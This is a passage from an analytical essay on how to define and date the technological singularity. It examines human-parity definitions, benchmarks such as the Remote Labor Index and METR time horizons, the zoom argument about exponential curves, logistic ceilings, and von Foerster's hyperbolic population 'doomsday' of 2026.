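The percentages are on different scales, so they don't show which of these fields is closest to human level. Still, a model that solves nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems did worse than the freelancer on about four in five projects. If AI keeps developing this unevenly, it could transform mathematics, and perhaps AI research, long before the parity date.

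### Tasks that require a human

Some tasks seem closed to machines however capable they become. A computer cannot serve on a jury or win an Olympic marathon, because the law and the rules of the sport reserve these for people. Read literally, "everything humans can do" includes both, so computers could not match humans until the rules changed. If jury service were the only task left, a parliament could bring about the singularity by admitting AI jurors, even if no machine had improved.

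The AI Impacts instruction to ignore any advantage of simply being human avoids this. For a juror, that means ignoring eligibility. Testers could still use a mock trial to score a machine on the rest of the task, which is following the evidence, judging whether witnesses are reliable and arguing with the other jurors. Ignoring eligibility leaves much less of the marathon, because the event exists to find out which human is fastest, and a motorcycle already covers the distance faster than any runner. In chess, too, machines have long played better than the world champion but can't hold the title.

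So the instruction does narrow "everything", but in these cases it removes only a status that no amount of skill could earn. The cases are harder when people want a human for less formal reasons. A concert audience may want a human pianist, and a dying patient may want a person in the room. Hiding who did the work is one way to separate skill from status. If listeners still prefer the human pianist without knowing which performance is which, the machine plays worse. If they prefer the human only when they know, their preference is for humans as such, which doesn't count under the instruction.

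That test doesn't work for being someone's friend for twenty years, or their mother, because much of the value depends on who does it. In these cases the instruction either removes the task entirely or leaves only parts of it, such as remembering birthdays and giving sensible advice, that few people would call friendship. Under this instruction, "everything" means everything whose value doesn't depend on a human doing it. This seems the right reading for forecasts about technology, but it leaves out a good deal of ordinary life.

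### People who work with AI

The formal parity definition gives each task a fixed human score, but in practice people work with machines, and their scores rise as the machines improve. Suppose a translator working alone scores 80, translation software scores 85, and the translator correcting the software's draft scores 92. The software has matched the translator who works alone but not the one who uses it. If a new version of the software reaches 92, the translator who corrects its drafts may reach 96.

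People using a machine can submit its work unchanged when they can't improve it, so if they can tell when that is, they never score below the machine alone. The machine can at best tie with them, which happens once the human adds nothing. A definition that required the machine to outperform people who use it could therefore never be met.

The obvious remedy is to freeze the human standard. The Remote Labor Index does this by comparing machines with the freelancer's original work, regardless of what freelancers could now produce with newer tools. The standard has to be a person with the tools of a stated year rather than an "unaided" human, since a surgeon can't operate without a scalpel. Freezing it also prevents machines from reaching parity without improving, which could otherwise happen if people stopped practising a skill because machines do it and human scores fell.

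The drawback of a frozen comparator is that it gradually stops resembling the people machines compete with. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of freelance work, combining tasks in new ways, and giving AI-related projects larger budgets and more hours. These findings are about demand, come from a company that sells AI, and are only indirect evidence that the human standard is rising. But if new combinations of tasks count as new tasks, they lengthen the list of tasks machines must match and may postpone parity.

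### One task as a stand-in for all

Testing everything is so laborious that some people track one task they consider revealing instead, as the Italian translation company Translated did in 2022. In its announcement, published by MultiLingual as *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022), the company defined the singularity as the time when AI will equal human intelligence and claimed to have measured how fast it is approaching.

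The measure, Time to Edit, is the number of seconds per word that professional translators spend checking and correcting a machine's suggestion. Translated says in *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* that it collected over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The Next Web (2023) reports that the average fell almost linearly from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds, and would reach 1 second in around five years, or about 2028. A top translator needs roughly one second per word to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. Translated defines the singularity as the date when machine translations take no longer than that to check and correct.

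As a measure of machine translation, this has real strengths. It comes from people doing their ordinary work, and it captures effort that automatic scores miss, such as the time spent puzzling over a sentence with one wrong character. But the company's choice of data weakens it:

- It left out sentences that translators didn't edit, so the suggestions that were already good enough disappear from the average.
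- It left out sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, some of which would have been the hardest.
- It kept only six languages for which machines have plenty of data: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

An average over what remains could reach one second while machines still failed on difficult sentences or less common languages. The straight line may not last either. Translated hypothesizes that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources than the one before. If so, the line will flatten when those resources stop growing so fast.

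The larger problem is generalizing from translation to everything else. A good forecast for translation would give only the earliest possible date for parity at everything, unless translation were the last task on which computers matched humans. Translated suggests something close to that last possibility by calling language by far the most complex problem in AI and saying that it requires an accurate model of reality. Even if that is true, a machine that translates an electrician's manual perfectly could still be unable to hold a screwdriver.

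The claim also comes from a company that sells translation and promotes its own translation software. In the same announcement, the company says that machines "won't ever replace humans" and predicts at least a tenfold increase in requests for professional translations, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that equals human intelligence. According to a commentary in MultiLingual, Translated's singularity is closer to what others call human parity in translation, which is also a vague term.

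### Three ways to repair the definition

One repair is to require only a share of the tasks. In the five-task example, a threshold of 80% brings the parity date forward from 2068 to 2044, and 60% brings it forward to 2031. A single late task then no longer sets the date, but the definition no longer requires "everything", and no percentage is an obvious choice. The date also depends on how the list-maker divides the work. If the rewiring is split into ten smaller tasks, all with a matching date of 2068, only four of the 14 tasks are matched by 2044, and the 80% threshold isn't reached until 2068. Under the original definition, this split doesn't change the date.

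Another is to count only remote work, which removes robotics from the question and makes testing much easier. But this excludes nursing, plumbing, cooking and most other manual work. It also leaves smaller disputes about what belongs on the list. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* discusses why OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree about how much remote work AI can do. OpenAI tested self-contained tasks with detailed instructions, while the Index uses the vaguer briefs that real clients write. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the projects in the Index and two similar tests are still too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

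Requiring cost parity, a milder version of the cost condition in HLMI, can only delay the date. Machines must then match people in quality at no greater expense, which is closer to what an employer wants to know, but the definition no longer depends on capability alone. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, against a median freelance price of $200. A machine that spent the full $150 would pass where freelancers charge $200 but fail where they charge $100 for the same work. Since machines have to stay at the human standard, a fall in wages or a rise in the price of computing could also undo a parity date that someone had already announced.

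A definition can combine the first two repairs. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), separates depth of performance from breadth of tasks, and a definition can relax either. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick relaxes both. He counts an AI as AGI if it equals most experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers, which excludes physical work and dealing with other people. Fable 5.2 wrote him a research paper that he thought better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it was 182 pages long and not publishable. It also built a website recreating a famously hard poetry course, and the first version was accurate but joyless. Mollick judged that the model "almost" met his definition. The remaining gaps were largely in taste and judgement, and he found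 them harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

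## Why an exponential curve has no special point

All of these repairs still date the singularity by comparing machines with people. Growth accounts instead date it by a special point in the shape of a curve. An exponential curve has no such point, because any two stretches of it that cover the same number of years have the same shape. This is the zoom argument. The proof takes one line, but people who accept it draw different conclusions from it. Some think the singularity will never come, some that it will come when the curve gets high enough, and some that it has already begun.

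### A curve that never changes shape

Suppose a quantity starts at A in year 0 and grows exponentially at rate g, so that it stands at A·exp(gt) in year t. Its doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 0.69/g. After another s years it stands at

A·exp(g(t + s)) = exp(gs) × A·exp(gt)

The multiplier exp(gs) does not contain t. Moving s years along the curve therefore multiplies every value by the same number, wherever one starts.

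Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and we compare a chart of it from 1850 to 1950 with a chart from 1950 to 2050. Every value on the later chart is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the matching value on the earlier one. If each vertical axis is just tall enough for the final value, the curves look identical and only the axis labels differ.

An exponential curve has a characteristic length of time, its doubling time, but no characteristic date. The shape of the curve on a chart depends on how many doublings the chart covers, not on which ones. With the same doubling time, a ten-year chart shows a gentle slope, while a thousand-year chart looks flat until a nearly vertical rise at the right-hand edge. The common claim that the curve looks the same at every zoom level is therefore slightly too strong.

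### Where the knee appears

A chart that covers several doublings does seem to have a special point. This is the knee, where the line appears to turn from flat to steep. Take a square chart whose vertical axis runs from zero to the final value. A reasonable place to put the knee is where the drawn line climbs at 45 degrees, since it runs mostly sideways before that and mostly upwards afterwards. If the chart covers W years and ends in year T, a 45-degree line gains the chart's full height, A·exp(gT), in W years. The slope of the curve is g times its value, so the knee is where

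g·A·exp(gt) = A·exp(gT)/W

Cancelling A and taking logarithms gives

t = T − ln(gW)/g

With a ten-year doubling time, g is 0.0693 per year. On a 100-year chart, gW is 6.93 and its natural logarithm is 1.94, so the knee is 1.94/0.0693, or about 28, years before the right-hand edge.

| Chart ends in | Knee on a 50-year chart | Knee on a 100-year chart | Knee on a 200-year chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1882 | 1872 | 1862 |
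| 1950 | 1932 | 1922 | 1912 |
| 2000 | 1982 | 1972 | 1962 |
| 2050 | 2032 | 2022 | 2012 |

All twelve knees are on the same curve. Ending the chart 50 years later moves the knee 50 years later, and doubling the chart's width moves it one doubling time earlier. If the knee is instead defined as the sharpest bend in the drawing, it comes five years earlier on each chart and moves in the same way.

Kurzweil relied on the knee in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed but turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". Amit Patel, who blogs as amitp (2005), objected that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent knee moves when someone replots the curve at a different scale, and it always lies near the right-hand edge, so people will always think that it has just happened. Patel found only one other person making this point online, the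 investor Steve Jurvetson, who said that anyone who waits five years and plots again will see the knee five years further on. This follows from the formula, since adding five to T adds five to t.

Keith Duggar, a reader of amitp, corrected Patel for calling exponential curves "scale-free". In mathematics the word describes functions such as 1/x, which keep their shape when the horizontal axis is stretched, and an exponential does not. Another reader defended Kurzweil by suggesting that the knee might be the point at which a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, which for the internet came some time before 2000. He admitted that this was hard to make precise. It also depends on how people live, so a chart of the number of computers on the network would not show it.

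### Kelly's phantom and Kurzweil's reply

The technology writer Kevin Kelly posted *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his blog, The Technium, in 2006 and reposted it in 2026. He argues that if the singularity is the place where a plotted exponential turns nearly vertical, it will be at the end of the chart whenever anyone draws one. In his example, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for any forecaster of the time. Kelly concludes that the singularity is always near and never comes, and calls it "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively".

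He later added charts by Philip Winston that illustrate this. In the first, the curve seems to turn vertical 30 years from now. Winston then repeatedly extends the chart by ten years, and each time the part that looked vertical becomes flat and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. If the quantity doubles every year, the vertical axis must cover a range 1,024 times as large for each extra decade, so on a chart ten centimetres high, the old peak would shrink to a tenth of a millimetre. The last chart uses a logarithmic axis, on which the line is equally steep throughout.

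In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he objects to Kelly's use of his "Countdown to Singularity" chart, whose time axis is also logarithmic. He says his metaphor is the event horizon, not a point of infinite growth.

Kurzweil argues that two stretches of an exponential curve can look the same but have different effects. His example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later it grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million, and this changed how people lived. Both are eightfold increases and look identical on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil says exponential growth becomes explosive when it reaches "transformative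 levels".

People often notice ratios rather than amounts, in which case each doubling should feel much like the one before, however high the curve has climbed. A commenter on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, gives the example of a punched-card machine that could perform a hundred operations a second. It transformed bookkeeping, but nobody would notice a hundred extra operations on a computer that performs billions. Kurzweil's example of the level mattering works because the number of nodes can be compared with the number of people in the world. A network of 80,000 nodes can't reach most of them, and one of 80 million might begin to. So his reply does answer Kelly, but by adding a fact that is not in the curve. To turn "transformative levels" into a date, he would also have to say what those levels are.

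In 2026 a reader named Michael raised a different objection with Kelly. He accepted the argument for smooth exponentials, but said that the singularity was really about a phase transition, not the rate of change. In a phase transition, the rules by which the parts of a system work together change abruptly even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. For example, the total heat supplied to a kettle on a steady flame rises in a straight line, with nothing in that line to mark when the water boils. Kelly agreed with Michael and said he had conflated the two ideas. He added that a phase transition could come "any day now".

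This concession weakens his essay less than it seems to, because he had already written in 2006 that a shift to a new level of organisation was coming, comparable to the invention of language, and that people would recognise it only afterwards. It does narrow what the zoom argument can prove. The argument defeats any definition that relies on a special point on an exponential curve, but it can't rule out events that happen when the quantity reaches a certain level.

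### Altman's gentle singularity

Kelly infers from the smooth curve that the singularity never arrives, while Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, infers that people are already living through it. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025) opens by saying that humanity is past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started".

Most readers in 2025 would have seen nothing of the kind around them. Altman's explanation is that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve, and that wonders soon become routine. If a quantity doubles every year, it will gain 1,023 times its present level over the next ten years, whereas it gained slightly less than its present level over the past ten. The same comparison holds at every point on the curve, so no year feels like the turning point.

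This is a good account of how a singularity could feel ordinary, but it is not evidence that one has begun, because a person at any point on the curve, such as 1975, would have had the same view. For evidence, Altman reports that scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive, and that researchers now use AI to speed up AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explains that "takeoff" is the AI field's term for the moment when AI starts to improve itself, and notes that Altman was not yet claiming that it does so without people. Altman's announcement therefore depends on a feedback loop between AI and AI research, and the smooth curve does not support it.

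The feedback loop also fits badly with a steady exponential. Altman imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month, and says the rate of progress would then be quite different. If so, the doubling time would shrink. Progress could still be smooth, but it would no longer be exponential, so the zoom argument would no longer apply.

### A reference level from outside the curve

Exponential growth is common and does not by itself make a quantity special. Felten's example in the Princeton CITP post is a savings account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. No date on that curve stands out, but the owner can work out when the balance will reach a particular level, such as the price of a car.

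The parity definition works in the same way. Suppose that a single number measures how well machines do some task, and that human level is H times today's machine level. Machines reach it when exp(gt) = H, which gives

t = ln(H)/g

This is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. If H is 1,000 and machines improve twofold every year, then g is 0.693, ln(1,000) is 6.91, and the crossing comes in 9.97 years. The Arpanet in Kurzweil's example also took ten years to grow from 10,000 nodes to 10 million, because that was a thousandfold increase at one doubling a year.

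Nobody knows H precisely, so it is worth seeing what happens when the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Human level as a multiple of today's (H) | Years to crossing, doubling every year | Years to crossing, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

A tenfold error in estimating the computing power of human-level intelligence shifts the predicted date by 3.3 doublings, whatever that level is. If computing power doubles every year, that is a little over three years, so forecasters who disagree greatly about the human brain can still give similar dates. Kurzweil estimates that simulating every region of the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At the same growth rate, that hundredfold range shifts the date by less than seven years. The forecast is more sensitive to the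 growth rate, because if each doubling takes twice as long, the whole wait does too.

If someone redraws the chart every year, the knee always appears 28 years before the right-hand edge, so its date keeps moving, while the crossing date stays the same. After s years, H has shrunk by a factor of exp(gs), so the crossing is s years closer. Changing the vertical axis doesn't move the crossing either, because human level is rescaled along with the curve. The zoom argument therefore doesn't refute the parity definition. For a list of tasks, each with its own H and growth rate, the parity date is the latest of the crossings.

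An exponential curve doesn't change where it crosses human level. If machine ability doubles every year, it goes from half of human level to human level in the year before the crossing, and to twice human level in the year after. A commenter on amitp's post recalls a French children's puzzle in which water lilies double their area every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The pond is half covered on day 29. Day 30 is a disaster for everything living in the water, but only because of the pond's size. In a larger pond, the lilies would have grown past that area at the same rate. If progress does speed up after machines match people, the cause has to be something that machines start doing at that level.

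### Measuring AI against human time

The research organisation METR has plotted AI progress on a scale with such outside levels. It times software engineers on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which is called the system's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as four minutes and describes the use of an external scale, human working time, as the key idea of METR's chart.

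The exponential growth of time horizons has no special point, but a month's work is a meaningful level for them to reach. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes METR's original report, which found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 and forecast that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. The crossing formula shows where such a forecast comes from. For a system with a one-hour horizon, a working month of about 167 hours is 7.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, reaching it takes 52 months, or a little over four years.

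METR's statistical model also shows how an outside level can give a featureless curve a midpoint. In the version that Ge and his co-authors describe, a system with horizon h succeeds on a task that takes a person L hours with probability

1/(1 + (L/h)^β)

where β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take β = 1 and a task of fixed length. When the horizon is a quarter of that length, the system succeeds 20% of the time. As the horizon doubles again and again, the success rate rises to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. If horizons grow exponentially and β stays the same for every system, the success rate on any one task follows an S-shaped curve over time, and its midpoint is the date on which the horizon equals the length of the task. The horizon has no special date, but every task has one.

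The scale has a weakness that also affects the zoom argument. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let a task's difficulty for AI depend on the time it takes humans in whatever way best fitted the data, as long as longer tasks were never easier. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But the zoom argument relies on every part of the curve looking the same, which is true when horizons are plotted in minutes. When they are plotted by difficulty, some doublings are larger steps than others, and the curve has features that the chart in minutes does not show.

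### Growth that levels off

A more basic objection is that real quantities don't grow exponentially for long. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows S-curves, which only look exponential in their early stages. The simplest is the logistic curve

X(t) = M/(1 + exp(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. It arises when the growth at any time is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field are a standard case. A few rabbits produce few offspring, and a field that is nearly full has little room for more, so the population grows fastest when the field is half full.

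The midpoint of a logistic curve is a special point of a kind that an exponential lacks, and no choice of axis moves it. But it is a strange candidate for the singularity, because the percentage growth rate, α(1 − X/M), falls from the beginning and has halved by the midpoint.

The midpoint is also very hard to predict. When an S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential it resembled at the start is only 11% above it. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, and Modis takes this as the stage at which nobody could still confuse the two. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. Cumulative oil production in the United States fitted an exponential about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951.

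Modis agrees that exponentials have no knees. He tries to make sense of Kurzweil's knee by defining it as the time when a growing quantity begins to seriously affect society, and he estimates how much growth is left at that stage. For oil, he chooses the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, and finds that production was at 7% of its ceiling. He gets about 8% for world population in the mid-19th century, and 12.5% for transistors on a chip at the time he was writing. He concludes that a quantity at its "knee" can grow by at most a factor of about 14, which he thinks is far too little for a singularity.

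That limit depends on ceilings that he mostly estimates from fitted curves, which are unreliable. His curve for world population since 1900 stays below 10 billion this century, but the one he fits to the past two thousand years rises toward 1.75 trillion by 2700. He also wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and more than nine in ten Americans use it today. He did allow for a new wave of growth after a decade or so, but a ceiling is a weak limit if later growth can raise it.

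According to Modis, Kurzweil answers that each technology levels off but another takes over, so a series of small S-curves keeps the overall trend exponential. Modis replies that such a series is itself part of a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts, and the total still levelled off. He is surely right that there is a ceiling somewhere, but the early part of the larger curve, like that of the small ones, gives almost no indication of how high it will go.

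Ge and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the objection to AI in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They also built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the underlying language model and one for the abilities it gains from training to reason step by step. In that model, the reasoning curve passes its midpoint in June 2026, and only new breakthroughs could keep growth exponential after that. They cautioned that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

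Later results count against their simple S-curve. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have roughly tripled between June 2025 and May 2026, when METR added the last system to its chart. Nguyen and Fithian still describe the growth up to then as exponential. Any nearby ceiling must therefore be higher than the simple fit implied.

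The height of the ceiling affects the parity date much more than the S-shape does. Suppose again that human level is 1,000 times today's machine level and that the machine level doubles every year at first, but that its growth is logistic.

| Ceiling, compared with human level | Years until machines match humans |
|---|---|
| no ceiling | 10.0 |
| 10 times as high | 10.1 |
| 2 times as high | 11.0 |
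| 10% higher | 13.4 |
| 10% lower | never |

If Modis's factor of 14 applied here, machines would stall at 1.4% of human level and never reach parity. With a ceiling of ten times human level, the slowdown would delay parity by about eight weeks.

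## Growth curves that do have a special point

Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbolic curve has a special date, its finite-time singularity. The difference comes from a small change in the growth law.

### How growth can reach infinity on a date

Take the growth law

dy/dt = k·y^(1+e)

where y is the growing quantity, k is a positive constant, and e is a number that sets how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. (It is not the base of natural logarithms.) Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g = k·y^e. If e is 0, that rate never changes and growth is exponential. If e is 1, doubling the level doubles the growth rate.

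To solve the equation for positive e, first collect the y terms on one side:

y^(−1−e) dy = k dt

Then integrate from the present, when t is 0 and y is y₀:

(y₀^(−e) − y^(−e))/e = kt

Solving for y gives

y = (y₀^(−e) − ekt)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks at a steady rate, and y becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at t = 1/(e·k·y₀^e). Since k·y₀^e is today's growth rate, g₀,

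time left = 1/(e × g₀)

The table applies this to a quantity that is now growing at 3% a year.

| e | Time left | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end date | same length |
| 0.1 | 333 years | 7% shorter |
| 0.5 | 67 years | 29% shorter |
| 1 | 33 years | 50% shorter |
| 2 | 17 years | 75% shorter |

The same result is easy to see without calculus. If doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, each one takes half the remaining time, so they all fit within 4 years. When each doubling takes half as long as the last, e is 1. The growth rate at the start is 25% a year, so the formula also gives 1/(1 × 0.25) = 4 years.

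The year of such a singularity depends on the starting value as well as the growth law. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* calls the singularity "movable" for this reason. The paper also gives an equation in which the quantity stays finite on the critical date and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

Felten argues in his Princeton CITP post that a literal singularity requires faster-than-exponential growth, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. By his count, Moore's law had produced 33 doublings in about fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, but because each doubling took a constant 18 months, it came no closer to infinity. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and thought virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

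The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed that last claim in the comments. He wrote that the human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He didn't expect growth rates to rise forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose much further, for instance to 100% a year.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues, as Felten does, that positive feedback loops produce exponentials, not singularities. That is true when e is 0, as with compound interest, but when e is positive, the feedback drives growth to infinity at a finite date.

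### Zooming in on a hyperbola

The simplest hyperbola, C/(T − t), is the case where e is 1. If C is 100, it takes these values as it approaches T:

| Years before T | Value | Years before T | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

A chart of the left half covers 90 years, and a chart of the right half covers 9. If the second chart's vertical axis covers ten times the range, the two curves are identical. Anyone can repeat this indefinitely with charts that cover shorter periods closer to T.

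So a hyperbola has a special point even though it also looks the same under zoom, which means that sameness under zoom does not, by itself, rule out a special point. The zoom has to be centred on T. Zooming in on a date 50 years before T shows a curve that gets straighter, as any smooth curve does. An exponential has no special point because, unlike a hyperbola, it keeps its shape when shifted along the time axis.

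Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes the same distinction and measures the pace of growth by the "growth time", which is one divided by the growth rate. On a simple hyperbola, the growth time always equals the time left until the singularity, so it is 300 years when the singularity is 300 years away and 200 years a century later.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

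Population supplied the best-known finite date. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. As Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, recounts, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the values they found, which make the formula

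N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola.

The scientists who made the 1960 prediction had a reason to expect this shape. Crowding and competition eventually stop fruit flies in a jar from multiplying. But the scientists argued that humans cooperate, and that a larger population cooperates better and so grows faster, as Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains. This makes e positive in the growth law above.

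The predicted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the choice of the 13th was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the margin of error in von Foerster's paper was five and a half years either way.

The date has now passed. The table compares the formula with the approximate real population.

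| Date | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The formula predicted population well for thirty years and then failed completely. In the 1960s and 1970s it beat the standard projections, which kept underestimating growth, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). But to stay on the curve, the population had to double ever faster. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the curve's doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

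People who have studied the formula disagree about when it stopped fitting the data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates it from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula became less accurate around 1993, and Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth until 2000.

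Distinguishing growth rates from population levels resolves much of this disagreement. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required growth of only 0.99/58.87, or 1.7%, in 1968, so the population was growing faster than the curve. It was also already slightly above the curve. When growth slowed, the population at first drifted back towards the curve. It fell visibly below only in the 1990s, after growth had been slowing for more than two decades.

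This happened because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. Pielke links the change to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Birchenall similarly argues that von Foerster mistook the demography of his own time for a permanent rule, and notes that someone who extrapolated the New Stone Age trend from 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

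Von Foerster probably didn't make the mistake in earnest. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies to Birchenall that von Foerster's paper was tongue in cheek, and that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to control the population. The paper's claim was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Read that way, it correctly gave a date by which the pattern had to end, but it didn't predict how much earlier the end would come. The growth rate peaked 58 years before that date.

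The deadline also depends on which years go into the fit. Yakovenko plots one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic, this should fall in a straight line and reach zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight and points to 2030, but the estimates for the centuries before 1700 point to 3130. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the 1960 paper, calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted its doomsday to within 300 years. By Yakovenko's fit, someone with good population figures in 1690 would have been wrong by eleven centuries. He attributes the change in the trend to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

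Yakovenko's own forecast may soon prove wrong. Instead of a singularity, he predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already about 8.3 billion, and the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The comparison isn't exact, because he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, but those figures had reached 8.06 billion by 2023, only 0.17 billion below his predicted peak.

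### Kurzweil's Countdown chart

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Near* covers a far longer period and looks at first like evidence for a finite date. It plots major events in biological and technological evolution on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line.

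The line stops about 30 years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to fall in the present. Kelly went further in his post on The Technium, claiming that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at time zero, "that is, now".

Three invented histories show what such a chart can reveal. In the first, events happen every 50 years. In the second, their frequency grows exponentially, doubling each century until it reaches one a year at the chart's zero. In the third, the gap before the next event is always half the time left until zero.

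| Years before zero | Gap, steady events | Gap, exponential | Gap, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 years | 1,024 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 2 years | 50 years |
| 10 | 50 years | 1.07 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 1.01 years | 0.5 years |

On a log-log chart of the gap between events against the time left, steady events give a level line, and exponential growth gives a curve that drops steeply and then levels off at about one year. Only the hyperbolic history gives a straight, sloping line, because its gap becomes ten times shorter whenever the time left does. If the gap is a fixed fraction of the time left, the number of events per year is proportional to 1/(time left), which is a hyperbola. So Kelly's claim is false for steady and exponential histories, and he was also wrong to call the chart's pattern exponential. If Kurzweil's line is real, it describes growth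 much faster than exponential, with infinitely many major events before the time left reaches zero.

Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension as "utterly invalid". He says a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and nothing is about to end the growth. The log-log chart, according to him, was meant to show only that evolution has accelerated. He is right that the extension proves nothing, but the problem is the chart's zero point, not its logarithmic time axis. Zero is the present because Kurzweil chose to count back from it. Von Foerster also plotted population against the time left on a logarithmic axis, but he estimated the end date from the data.

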